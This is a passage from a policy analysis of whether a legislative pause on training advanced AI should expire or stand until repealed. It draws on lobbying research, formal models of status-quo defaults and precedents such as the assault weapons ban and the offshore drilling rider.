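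The measure is somewhat unfair to defenders. About 36 percent of the businesses wanted exactly what would have happened without a new law, so the best score they could get was 0. However, Dür and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out every group in this position. Businesses also ended up closer to the final policy than citizen groups did, even though policy had moved away from many of them. The median business position was 27, the median outcome was 50, and the median citizen group wanted 100.

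Businesses lost ground so often partly because of how the EU makes laws. The Commission proposes most legislation, gains responsibilities when its proposals pass, and avoids proposing things that are likely to fail. Of 125 proposals from 2008, 108 had become law by the time of the study and only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn. The status quo had therefore lost most of its advantage by the time an issue entered the sample.

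Businesses may have had more success before that point. Dür and colleagues cite earlier research in which businesses influenced the Commission's plans at an early stage. *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, a later conference abstract by Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, lists this possibility first among three objections to their finding. But many of the proposals in the sample were the opposite of what businesses wanted, which would be surprising if businesses controlled the agenda. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, makes the more cautious claim that businesses are no more influential than other interests.

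The European results suggest that the status quo advantage depends on who controls the agenda. A standing pause would therefore be well protected while congressional leaders had other priorities. If the president and the leaders of both chambers wanted to end it, its supporters would be in much the same position as the tire manufacturers, except that 41 senators could still block most bills.

The European study also scores expiring laws differently from the 98-issue study. Dür and colleagues measured success from the reversion point, meaning what happens if a proposal fails, because lobbyists care about that outcome. They note that the reversion point differs from existing policy when a law has a sunset clause. Suppose supporters of an expiring pause won a renewal with weaker terms. They would have gained by the European measure, since they would otherwise have had no pause, but policy would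 have moved away from them by the 98-issue study's measure.

### How money can matter without predicting the winner

Studies that correlate spending with success compare issues on which groups chose to spend different amounts, and those choices aren't random. A company has little reason to spend on an issue it will probably win anyway, and its opponents may respond to its spending.

Suppose each $1 million that defenders of a policy spend raises their chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and each $1 million that challengers spend lowers it by the same amount. The table shows three issues a researcher might then observe.

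| Issue | Defenders' chance if nobody spends | Defenders spend | Challengers spend | Defenders' actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | $0 | $0 | 80% |
| Threatened | 50% | $3 million | $0 | 80% |
| Contested | 80% | $4 million | $4 million | 80% |

Across many issues like these, the defenders' success is not correlated with their spending or with their advantage over the challengers. But money matters a great deal here, because if the defenders had spent nothing, their chance of success would have fallen to 50 percent on the threatened issue and 40 percent on the contested one.

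Real lobbying has some of both patterns. Resources on opposing sides of the 98 issues tended to rise together. To explain why this might happen, Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) proposed that groups often lobby legislators who already agree with them in order to stop opponents from changing those legislators' minds. According to the Independent Institute's review of McKay's book *Stealth Lobbying*, one of the book's main themes is that lobbyists' money collectively has little net effect on policy. If the two sides canceled each other out, we would expect a small net effect, but we could infer little from it about what would happen if one side stopped paying.

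Lobbying can also keep an issue out of a study's sample. An industry might dislike 100 proposed bills, persuade committee chairs to ignore 90 of them, and defeat 5 of the 10 that reach a vote. A study of the votes would find that the industry won half the time, although it stopped 95 of the 100 bills. The poll-based sample is less exposed to this problem than most, since it includes proposals that Congress never took up. The European sample is more exposed, because it includes only issues that were in a formal proposal.

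Opponents may weaken a bill even if it passes. In the formal model of *IG Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage*, a legislator writes a bill expecting interest groups to fight over it. A bill further from existing policy provokes stronger opposition and is less likely to pass, so a legislator who faces a powerful opponent has a reason to propose a smaller change. If the modest bill passes, a researcher who counts wins and losses would record a defeat for the opponents, even though the expectation of their opposition had weakened it.

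Wolton (2016), in *Lobbying, Inside and Out*, similarly distinguishes inside lobbying, which aims to change what a bill contains, from outside lobbying, which aims to change whether it passes. Studies of whether bills pass can easily miss inside lobbying. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay found some evidence of it in the 2009 health reform debate. Lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for members of the committee writing the bill were four times as likely as other lobbyists to have their requests introduced as amendments. Amendments backed by lobbying groups were twice as likely as others to end up in the law. Lobbyists may have raised money for members who already agreed with them, so the fundraisers may not have caused all of these differences.

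A pause would have many details of this kind. The Sanders data center bill, for instance, applies to sites above 20 megawatts that meet certain technical conditions. A company that got Congress to raise the threshold might escape the pause without publicly fighting to end it.

Researchers also have trouble telling influence from luck. A group can get what it wants because officials already wanted the same thing, and Dür and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure of success. Asking lobbyists doesn't solve it because, according to Animal Ask, they tend to overestimate their success compared with objective measures.

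The results also depend on how researchers measure lobbying. According to the review of research on Congress, Burstein and Linton (2002) collected 230 estimates of the effect of political organizations from 53 articles. About half were statistically significant, and about a fifth were large enough to matter in practice. Measures of resources alone were associated with policy 45 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for measures that also covered what organizations did with their resources.

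### Attempts to isolate the effect of lobbying

To get around these problems, researchers look for something that changes how much a group lobbies but has no other connection to the outcome. Goldstein and You (2017) used direct flights to Washington, which make it easier for a city to lobby there. They estimated that spending 10 percent more on lobbying brought a city 10 percent more in earmarks, funds that Congress directs to a particular recipient. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* converts this into a return of about $50 for each extra dollar, since cities spent around $20,000 on average and received around $1 million in earmarks.

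The method fails if flights affect funding in some other way. According to the review, a member of Congress might know a city better because it has a direct flight, and send it more money for that reason. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) found a smaller return, about $5 in earmarks for each extra dollar of lobbying, and only for universities with a representative on the committees that allocate spending. In any case, earmarks are a poor guide to lobbying on a pause because they are small and obscure, and few people have a reason to oppose any particular one.

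Energy policy is a closer comparison, because powerful companies are often on both sides. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Kang studied energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Her statistical model assumes that companies choose how much to spend while expecting their opponents to do the same. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law. But the policies were worth so much to companies that the average return on lobbying was still above 130 percent.

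According to the review, Kang also found that proposals that failed in one Congress were unlikely to pass in later ones. This suggests that a standing pause might be fairly safe once it had survived its first serious repeal attempt. But the finding may only mean that weak proposals keep failing, and support for lifting a pause could grow as AI became more valuable.

Meng and Rode found a larger effect in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019). They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. It passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode estimated which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill by looking at how their stock prices moved as its prospects changed. They concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage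 points.

This is a net effect, so it includes lobbying by companies that wanted the bill to pass. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, and additional spending had diminishing returns for both. The companies that expected to lose were also defending existing policy, so we can't tell which of these gave them the advantage. The estimate also covers only one bill, but a fight over major limits on a rich industry is probably a closer comparison for an AI pause than a typical energy provision is.

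A few researchers have run experiments instead. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. The organization told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often for people described as donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, existing friendships or shared opinions can't explain the difference. But the experiment measured access to officials, and a meeting may not change a vote.

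*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no detectable effect of lobbying on legislators. This is the most direct evidence that lobbying might be weak, but it is a limited guide to an AI pause. If lobbying works mainly by influencing what leaders put on the agenda, experiments that contact individual legislators at random would miss much of its effect. They also can't reproduce a years-long, industry-wide campaign with donations, advertising and hundreds of lobbyists.

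### Why a small effect can justify heavy spending

Lobbying is worth its cost when the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the amount spent. If ending a pause would bring AI companies $100 billion in profits, a lobbying campaign that raised the chance of ending it by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion on average. If the campaign cost $200 million, it would return five times its cost on average. Heavy spending by the industry would therefore make sense even if it almost never changed the outcome, and it wouldn't be good evidence that the companies expected to win.

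None of the samples was large enough to detect an effect of this size. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 38,000 issues in each comparison group to distinguish a success rate of 41 percent from one of 40 percent. Detecting even a ten-point difference would take about 380 issues in each group. A study of 98 issues could easily miss an effect large enough to matter to both sides.

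If the returns on lobbying are so good, it is puzzling that companies don't spend more. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this question about campaign contributions, and the review applies it to lobbying. American carmakers spent about $70 million on lobbying in 2019, when the market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars. Lobbying may have little effect. But it may also be that each additional dollar achieves less than the one before, as Meng and Rode found, or that opponents respond to any increase. Companies also have a reason to let others pay, since a lobbying victory often benefits a whole industry.

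That last restraint would be weaker for a pause. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so each would get a large share of the benefit from ending a pause on training them. Each would have good reason to pay for the campaign even if its rivals contributed nothing.

However much safety advocates valued a pause, it would bring them no profits to spend on defending it, so they would depend on donors, volunteers or other industries that wanted the pause to continue. The weak correlation between money and success is well supported, but it comes largely from issues where opponents were roughly matched. It doesn't establish that money would have little effect on an issue where only one side could keep spending.

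## A model of who must act under each default

The default can decide whether a pause continues even if lobbying changes no votes. Suppose 52 senators favor a pause, 48 oppose it, and neither camp will vote to end debate on the other's bill. If the pause is about to expire, its supporters need 60 votes to renew it and have 52, so it lapses. If it has no end date, its opponents need 60 votes to lift it and have 48, so it stays in force.

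Now suppose four senators switch sides, so that 48 favor the pause and 52 oppose it. Even though the majority has changed, the expiring pause still lapses and the standing pause still stays in force.

The ending rule determines whether the pause continues whenever between 41 and 59 senators favor the pause, because neither side then has the 60 votes needed to pass a law. With 60 or more supporters, the pause would continue under either rule, and with 40 or fewer it would end under either.

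A president who takes a side widens that range, because a veto raises the number of senators needed from 60 to 67. The table assumes that the House would agree with the Senate.

| President's position | Senators needed to renew an expiring pause | Senators needed to lift a standing pause | Number of pro-pause senators at which the default decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would sign either bill | 60 | 60 | 41 to 59 |
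| Opposes the pause | 67 | 60 | 41 to 66 |
| Favors the pause | 60 | 67 | 34 to 59 |

The default matters this much only because passing a law takes more than a majority. If 51 senators could pass any bill and the president always signed it, a pause would continue under either default if 52 senators supported it and end if only 48 did. The 60-vote requirement is the Senate's own rule, and a majority of senators can change how it applies, as they did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. Supporters of a standing pause who counted on 41 senators to block a repeal would be relying on the majority not to change that rule.

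### How the default affects the terms of a pause

The vote count treats a pause as all or nothing, but Congress could also weaken it or make it stricter. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how the default affects which terms can pass. They modeled an official, such as a school superintendent, who alone can propose a budget to local voters. The official knows what the voters want and seeks the largest budget they will approve. They vote only once, and if they reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law.

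Voters in this model can only compare the proposal with the fall-back. The worse the fall-back is for them, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

The same reasoning applies to the strictness of a pause, measured from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt). Suppose the legislator with the deciding vote wants 40 and dislikes a law more the further it is from 40. If a pause expires and leaves no limits, the fallback is 0, and she will accept anything up to 80. If a standing pause is at 60, she will accept only changes to between 20 and 60. The table shows what happens if one committee chair controls which bills get a vote.

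| What the chair wants | Expiring pause (fall-back of 0) | Standing pause (fall-back of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest possible pause | 80 | 60 |
| No limits at all | 0 | 20 |

Romer and Rosenthal considered only a proposer who wants more, so the second row extends their model. In this example, the choice of chair matters much more with an expiry clause. A chair who supports the pause can use the deadline to get a stricter one, while a chair who opposes it can let the pause expire by not holding a vote.

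Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about a 1976 bill that would have required Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years. Its sponsors wanted to end outdated programs, but if most legislators wanted a program to continue, the threat of a zero budget could help its agency get more money. This works only if the deciding legislator thinks a lapse would be very bad, so a senator who doesn't mind if a pause ends has no reason to accept a stricter one.

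A change in Oregon's default later provided a real test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a proposed levy, spending in many school districts would fall to zero or close to it. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" kept spending at the previous year's level or higher. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This is good evidence that defaults affect the terms a proposer can win, but Oregon's districts did put their levies to a vote, whereas Congress might never vote on renewing a pause.

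The default may matter less if a leader can make many proposals in a row. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a leader who can follow each vote with another proposal, which voters compare with the law left in place by the last vote. In the model, she always gets her favorite policy, whatever the original default was, even though the voters understand what she is doing.

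Their result requires a policy with enough separate parts for her to build a different majority at each step. If the policy varied only in strictness, a simple majority would reject further changes once the law matched what the middle legislator wanted. A pause could have enough parts if leaders combined it with chip exports, energy permits and research money. But in the United States each step would normally need floor time, 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, so a long series seems unlikely.

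### Why an expiring pause might return in a weaker form

Keith Krehbiel set out the best-known model of these hurdles in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He argued that the deciding vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster (an attempt to block a bill by prolonging debate) or overrides a veto. The legislators who cast these votes are called pivots.

In the version Magazinnik teaches in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, every legislator has a preferred policy on a single line. The legislator in the middle, called the median, proposes a bill or accepts the existing law. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes a three-fifths majority, then decides whether to end debate. Next, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and legislators can try to override a veto. Any existing policy between the pivots is stuck, because moving it in either direction would make one of them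 worse off. This range is called the gridlock interval.

Suppose the 41st most permissive senator wants a strictness of 30, the median senator wants 45, and the 41st strictest wants 60. If we ignore the president, a standing pause at 55 will stay there because 41 senators want at least 60 and will block any reduction, even though the median senator would prefer a weaker pause.

If the pause at 55 expires instead, the default drops to 0, which is well outside the gridlock interval. The 41st most permissive senator prefers anything up to 60 to no limits, so the median can pass a weaker renewal at 45. If that senator wanted only 10, no renewal above 20 could pass, and if she wanted 0, the pause would lapse. The vote count at the start of this section matches the last case, since it assumes that opponents prefer no pause to any version of one.

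*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* applies Krehbiel's model to renewals and concludes that they depend on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired. Two pauses with identical terms could therefore have different chances of renewal. A hesitant senator might vote to renew a pause if its expiry would leave AI companies free of federal rules soon after a disaster, but she might let it lapse if a licensing system would remain. A strong permanent law makes renewal less likely, but it also reduces the harm to safety if the pause lapses.

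Magazinnik lists several things that Krehbiel's model leaves out, including parties, interest groups and the majority party's control of the agenda. Agenda control probably makes the default stronger than it is in the model. If the majority leader refuses to schedule a vote, the default can stand even when 60 senators would vote to change it.

### When today's law is tomorrow's default

Legislators who expect a pause to be hard to lift may consider that when deciding whether to enact it. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) studied this problem in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*. In their basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, and their preferences change randomly between periods. Both must agree to a change, and the policy they end up with in one period is the default for the next. The players disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed.

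An earlier version, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), contains the voting rule behind this result. Let θ be how much a legislator likes a pause this period, so that a pause is worth θ to her and no pause is worth −θ. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight she puts on the future. V₀ is what she expects from the future if the next period starts without a pause, and V₁ is what she expects if it starts with one. She votes for the pause if

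θ > (δ/2)(V₀ − V₁).

Suppose θ is 2, δ is 0.9, V₀ is 10 and V₁ is 4. The right side is 2.7, so she votes against the pause even though she thinks it would be good policy now, because she worries about being unable to end it later. If the pause always expired after one period, the next period would start without a pause whichever way she voted. The right side would then be zero, and she would vote in favor.

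A pause may therefore pass only if it includes an expiry clause, and Dziuda and Loeper describe a case in which one player has to offer an expiry clause to get the other's agreement. For the same reason, a standing pause is harder to lift. A supporter who thinks development could safely resume this year may still vote against lifting the pause because she doubts she could get it back.

This effect can be large. In one of their examples, the players' current preferences agree 64 percent of the time, yet policy almost never changes if they care enough about the future. Requiring a larger majority strengthens the effect, because more people must agree and those people worry more about the next default. The effect disappears under simple majority rule. In *Dynamic pivotal politics*, Dziuda and Loeper (2018) combined this model with pivots like Krehbiel's and found that the effect also grows when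 policy conditions are volatile. AI changes quickly, so legislators may be especially reluctant to give up a favorable default.

Dziuda and Loeper conclude in the 2010 version of their paper that a fixed default, which they treat as equivalent to an automatic sunset, usually makes the players better off overall. Kysar argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), however, that in practice sunset clauses lack the benefits their proponents claim and harm the political process.

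Lasting laws also do better under some conditions in a different model. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to particular groups. In one version, spending on the public good lapses without a new agreement, and in the other it continues until a new law changes it. The parties spend more on the public good when spending continues by default. Both can expect to do better with lasting programs if they are patient, their preferences are fairly similar, and neither is likely to hold power for long.

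In Dziuda and Loeper's model, the players change their minds over time about which policy is best, while in the model by Bowen and colleagues, control of the budget moves between parties. If the danger from advanced AI will last for decades and the main risk to a pause is the next election, a standing pause looks better. If researchers might soon show that development is safe, or that the pause was a mistake, an expiry clause looks better. People may disagree about the ending rule because they disagree about how long the danger will last.

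A law can also adapt without a vote. Bowen and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, found that it is typically inefficient to rely only on programs that lapse or only on programs that last, and that sunsets or spending rules that depend on circumstances can help. A pause tied to a safety test would be a similar rule if both sides accepted the test's results.

### How long each kind of pause would survive

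The vote count applies to a single moment, but supporters would have to keep a pause in force through several elections. Let q be the chance that a standing pause is lifted during one two-year Congress, and let r be the chance that a Congress renews a pause that would otherwise expire when that Congress ends. After n Congresses, the standing pause survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the expiring pause survives with probability rⁿ. The two pauses are equally durable only if r = 1 − q.

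As a rough illustration, q could be between .17 and .32, the estimated success rates of challengers with few and with many resources in the study of 98 lobbying issues. Supporters of an expiring pause also need a new law, so r could be in the same range.

| | After one Congress | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pause, q = .17 | .83 | .69 | .57 |
| Standing pause, q = .32 | .68 | .46 | .31 |
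| Expiring pause, r = .32 | .32 | .10 | .03 |
| Expiring pause, r = .17 | .17 | .03 | .005 |

If the AI industry is the rich side and safety advocates are the poor side, q is .32 and r is .17. The standing pause then has a 31 percent chance of lasting six years, and the expiring pause has about a 0.5 percent chance.

For a pause that needs renewal to last as long as a standing pause, r would have to be between .68 and .83. Supporters would need to win renewals two to five times as often as challengers with similar resources won their campaigns in the study. That might be easy if Congress treats renewals as routine. If renewals succeed as often as repeals fail, the ending rule doesn't affect how long a pause lasts.

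The inputs come from ordinary lobbying issues, few of which involved an expiring law, so the table is more useful for showing how sensitive survival is to r and q than for predicting how long a pause would last.

The calculation also assumes that each Congress decides independently and that the odds stay the same. In the 98-issue study, existing policies seem to have become less likely to change over time. Policy changed on 31 percent of the issues in the first two years, but on only 15 percent of the remaining ones in the next two. A standing pause that survived its first Congress might likewise be more likely to survive the next.

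Renewals could be linked in the same way. Suppose half of all pauses have strong support and Congress renews them 60 percent of the time, while it renews the other half only 4 percent of the time. The average renewal rate is 32 percent, but about 11 percent of the pauses survive three renewals, compared with 3 percent in the table. A pause that had been renewed once would be more likely to be renewed again, because it would probably be one of the well-supported ones.

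Technical change could push the odds the other way. Callander and Martin (2025) call it policy decay when a fixed law fits the world less well as technology, society and the economy change. In their model, the need to repair the law lets the majority party demand other changes, so even moderate policies change often. A standing pause with a fixed limit on data center power could decay quickly as chips became more efficient. Supporters would then want Congress to update the limit, and opponents could use the same bill to weaken it.

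The required renewal rate also depends on the length of the term. If a pause ran for four years at a time and opponents did not try to repeal it between deadlines, it would need a renewal rate of only .46 to .69 to match a standing pause, because it would face half as many votes. But if opponents tried to repeal it early, as often and as successfully as they would a standing pause, the required rate would go back up to between .68 and .83.

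### The difference between the odds and the effort

A standing pause may be more likely to survive and still take more effort from its supporters to defend. The lobbying model in *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2024) helps to show that the chance of winning and the effort involved can change separately. In the model, the government uses its political capital to oppose an interest group, and the government's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined effort. If the government's effort is K and winning is worth π to the group, the group's best level of effort is √(Kπ) − K, or zero once K reaches π.

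This example assumes that lifting a pause is worth $400 million to a company. The table also gives the effort of the pause's defenders in dollars, although much of it could be a president's influence or the work of allied legislators.

| Defenders' effort | Company's best response | Chance that the company wins |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $75 million | 75% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
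| $225 million | $75 million | 25% |
| $400 million | $0 | 0% |

The company spends $75 million whether it is likely to win or lose. If the defense is strong enough, the company stops trying and saves money.

Langtry notes that a group defending existing policy may not need to lobby at all if nobody proposes a change, since legislators then have nothing to vote on. This helps safety advocates under a standing pause, but it helps the industry under an expiring one, which can end without a vote if congressional leaders lose interest in renewing it.

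Influence can be just as hard to see when an agency decides. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models rulemaking in which an industry lobbies harder against a stricter proposal and the agency dislikes being lobbied. The rule's final strictness is x − β/(2α), where x is the strictness the agency wants, β is how much it dislikes being lobbied, and α is how costly lobbying is for the industry. If x is 10, β is 4 and α is 0.5, the final strictness is 6. If β rises to 10, the agency proposes a rule that gives the industry everything it wants, and the industry doesn't lobby at all. A conditional pause could end this way, with weak rules and no visible campaign against it.

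If only Congress can end or renew a pause, the ending rule also determines when lobbying is needed. With an expiry date, both advocates and the industry can prepare for a known deadline. Advocates can spend several years raising money and preparing evidence for one campaign, and they can try to renew the pause early if they have 60 votes before the deadline.

Under a standing pause, the industry could wait for a friendly president, a recession or a new military rival before seeking repeal, and it could try again after every failure. Advocates would need only 41 senators to block repeal, instead of the 60 needed to renew an expiring pause, but they would need them for as long as the pause lasted. If support stayed at 55 senators for nine years and then fell to 40 for six months, an expiring pause would lapse at its first deadline, while a standing pause would last at least until support fell.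 Whether it survived those six months would depend on how quickly the industry could get a repeal bill through Congress.

The total cost to advocates might be the same under both rules. A $30 million renewal campaign every six years costs as much as $5 million a year spent keeping a blocking minority together. But donors and volunteers may respond to a deadline and lose interest when nothing seems to be happening, so the steady $5 million could be harder to raise. A group with a permanent staff and reliable funders could instead find the single large campaign harder.

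## Restrictions that had to be renewed

Legislatures extend most expiring laws, so the model's renewal rate of .17 to .32 is probably too low for many of them. But most expiring laws provide money, and the recipients ask for more of it. An AI pause would instead restrict an industry, and laws that do that have been renewed less consistently.

### Spending programs, state agencies and tax breaks

Congress often puts an end date on an authorization of appropriations, which is guidance to the spending committees on how much money a program should get. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026, but Congress had still appropriated $494 billion for activities linked to 512 of them. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* estimated that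 49 percent of such authorizations were at least ten years out of date, and the oldest had expired in 1980.

Linked authorizations made up 35 percent of the total in 2026 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures are not renewal rates, because the counts leave out every authorization that Congress renewed on time, and some of the unlinked programs may still get money under another description. Programs also survive partly because little ends when an authorization expires. The law that creates a program is often separate and stays in force, and Congress often waives its own rules against funding programs without a current authorization. A pause would not have this protection if its expiry clause repealed the ban itself.

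State sunset laws are a harder test, because they abolish an agency on a set date unless the legislature keeps it. Colorado passed the first in 1976, according to the Mercatus Center. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* reports that 34 more states later adopted some form of the process. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* reports that states abolished only about 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed from 1976 to 1989. Texas abolished about the same share, mostly minor agencies.

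Agencies have staff and allied lobby groups who want them to continue, which helps explain why about 87 percent survived. The article on Texas argues that the deadline still hurts agencies, because their supporters have to get a bill passed and their critics get a chance to raise complaints that a committee would otherwise have suppressed.

Regulations that need renewal do sometimes lapse. According to an account in the Alaska Legislature's committee files, Florida lawmakers let the state's trucking rules expire on July 1, 1980, after a university study and a state audit. They later took up safety regulation in two more bills, so the expiry had apparently removed rules that some lawmakers wanted along with ones they didn't.

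Temporary tax breaks have an even better record of being renewed than agencies. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Companies that claimed the credit wanted each extension, and few people had a reason to fight it. When the credit lapsed, Congress usually renewed it retroactively, so companies lost little from the gap. A late renewal would do much less for an AI pause, because a company that trained a powerful model during the gap would still have it.

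Lawmakers often bundle such extensions into larger bills. The November 2025 act that reopened the federal government, for example, had separate divisions extending farm and health programs (Congressional Record, 2025, table of contents). In all these cases, the people with the most at stake wanted the law to continue, whereas with a pause they would include the companies that wanted it to end.

### The assault weapons ban, which needed a bill of its own

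A federal ban on certain semiautomatic weapons, and on magazines holding more than ten rounds, took effect in September 1994 and was due to expire after ten years. In March 1996, the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it. The Senate never took up the bill, so the ban stayed in force. In 2004, the ban's supporters needed a new law to extend it, so the difficulty of getting a bill through Congress now worked against them.

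The U.S. Senate's *Assault Weapons Ban Reauthorization Act of 2004* (2004) would have replaced just one sentence, moving the date of repeal to September 13, 2014. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and supporters looked for a larger bill to attach the extension to.

Supporters of the assault weapons ban chose S. 1805, a bill to shield gun makers and sellers from lawsuits. On March 2, 2004, senators voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban, according to the official record reproduced in NRA-ILA's *Roll Call Vote On Feinstein Amendment ("Assault Weapons" Ban Extension)* (2004). The National Rifle Association (NRA), the leading gun rights lobby, had backed the bill. Once the bill contained the extension, the NRA killed it, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Congress passed the lawsuit protections in 2005 without the ban, so killing the 2004 bill only delayed the protections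 the NRA wanted.

President George W. Bush said he supported renewing the ban but opposed adding it to the lawsuit bill, according to Police1. In July, two Democratic senators, with a letter from three former presidents, asked him to press House leaders for a vote. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the extension was unlikely to pass even if the House voted on it.

The public mostly wanted the ban to continue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most of Public Wants the Assault Weapons Ban Extended* found that 71 percent of Americans favored an extension, as did 64 percent of people with a gun at home. Shortly before the deadline, support was still 68 percent, according to the center's *Two-Thirds of Public, One-Third of NRA Members Support Extending Assault Weapons Ban*. Congress returned from its recess with six days left and no plans to consider the extension. The ban expired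 on September 13, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* records, without a House vote on renewal.

The ban had 52 supporters and 47 opponents in the Senate, so neither side had the 60 votes needed to change the default. A permanent ban would probably have survived 2004, since its opponents were 13 votes short of repealing it. This is one of the clearest cases of an expiry clause ending a restriction, because the ban had already survived a House majority that wanted to repeal it.

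It is less clear that the ban would have lasted much longer, or that strong public support had ever become strong support in Congress. The ban may also have been too weak to inspire a harder fight for renewal. The Los Angeles Times cited experts who said manufacturers could make banned weapons legal with small modifications. One gun control advocate predicted nothing of substance would change in the industry once the ban ended. If companies learned to work around the technical limits of an AI pause, its supporters could also end up asking Congress to renew a law that did little.

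### The offshore drilling ban, renewed 26 times

Offshore drilling had a much richer industry behind it, yet Congress renewed a ban on it for a quarter of a century. The ban was a rider, a policy provision attached to a spending bill. It stopped the Interior Department from spending money on oil and gas leasing in parts of the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed that usually begins three nautical miles from shore. Companies can't drill there without a federal lease.

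Hagerty (2010), in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, lists the provision in a spending law for each of the 27 fiscal years from 1982 to 2008. That makes 26 renewals. (The law number given for 2007 belongs to the act that later dropped the ban, which looks like a slip.)

Congress often changed the ban's terms when renewing it. The rider covered about 45 million acres in 1985, 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and 84 million in 1990. The 1986 renewal removed protection from more than four-fifths of the area. In a count of renewals, 1986 is a success for the ban's supporters, although the oil industry won most of what it would have gained from a lapse.

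Yearly renewal also made long investments risky. The Interior Department plans leasing five years at a time, but companies couldn't know which areas would be open a year later, and some sued the government over disrupted leases. Hagerty notes that opponents of drilling saw the disruption as a benefit. A pause with a one-year term might similarly deter a company from starting a data center that takes several years to build, even if it expected the pause to end soon.

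The ban ended after several conditions changed in the same year. Crude oil prices nearly doubled to record levels, according to Humphries's August 2008 report, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*. Bush had promised to keep a separate presidential ban until Congress lifted its own, but on July 14 he lifted his first. On September 30, Congress passed a temporary spending law without the rider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*.

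Spending bills now left the ban out by default, so its supporters had to win a change to restore it. They did not get one in the full-year spending law of March 2009, even though Democrats by then held the presidency and both chambers. Most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico stayed closed because a 2006 law, separate from the yearly rider, barred leasing there until June 2022.

### The rider on gene-edited embryos

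A rider can also last when hardly anyone in Congress strongly defends it. Since December 2015, the law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stopped the agency from considering trials that involve gene-edited embryos. Section 734 of the fiscal year 2026 text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application for research in which scientists would create or modify a human embryo with a heritable genetic change. The law treats any such application as never received, so the trial can't go ahead.

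The rider came closest to ending in 2019, when Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on agriculture spending, left it out of his draft. Twelve days after the subcommittee approved that draft, the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Nita Lowey, the committee's chair, disliked the rider because it amounted to a blanket refusal, but she accepted it. Bishop changed his mind and came to see it as a safeguard until the committees that write health policy took up the subject.

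A Chinese scientist had announced the first gene-edited babies the year before, which helped the rider's supporters. Scientific American reported that they called the ban a necessary barrier against similar experiments. The organized opposition was small. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine wanted the FDA to be free to review careful proposals, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *U.S. House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies*. At least two groups of American scientists wanted to study a technique for creating embryos with DNA from three people. These opponents had far less money than the oil industry and little power to delay a bill funding farm programs and the FDA.

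Congress has kept passing the rider as part of much larger bills. In November 2025, leaders put the agriculture and FDA spending bill inside the measure to reopen the government, which the Senate advanced 60 to 40, Agri-Pulse reported. The same vote covered the shutdown, food aid, hemp regulation and many other things. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House bill for fiscal year 2027, which passed on June 4, 2026, has the same ban under the same section number.

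### Why text in a must-pass bill tends to stay there

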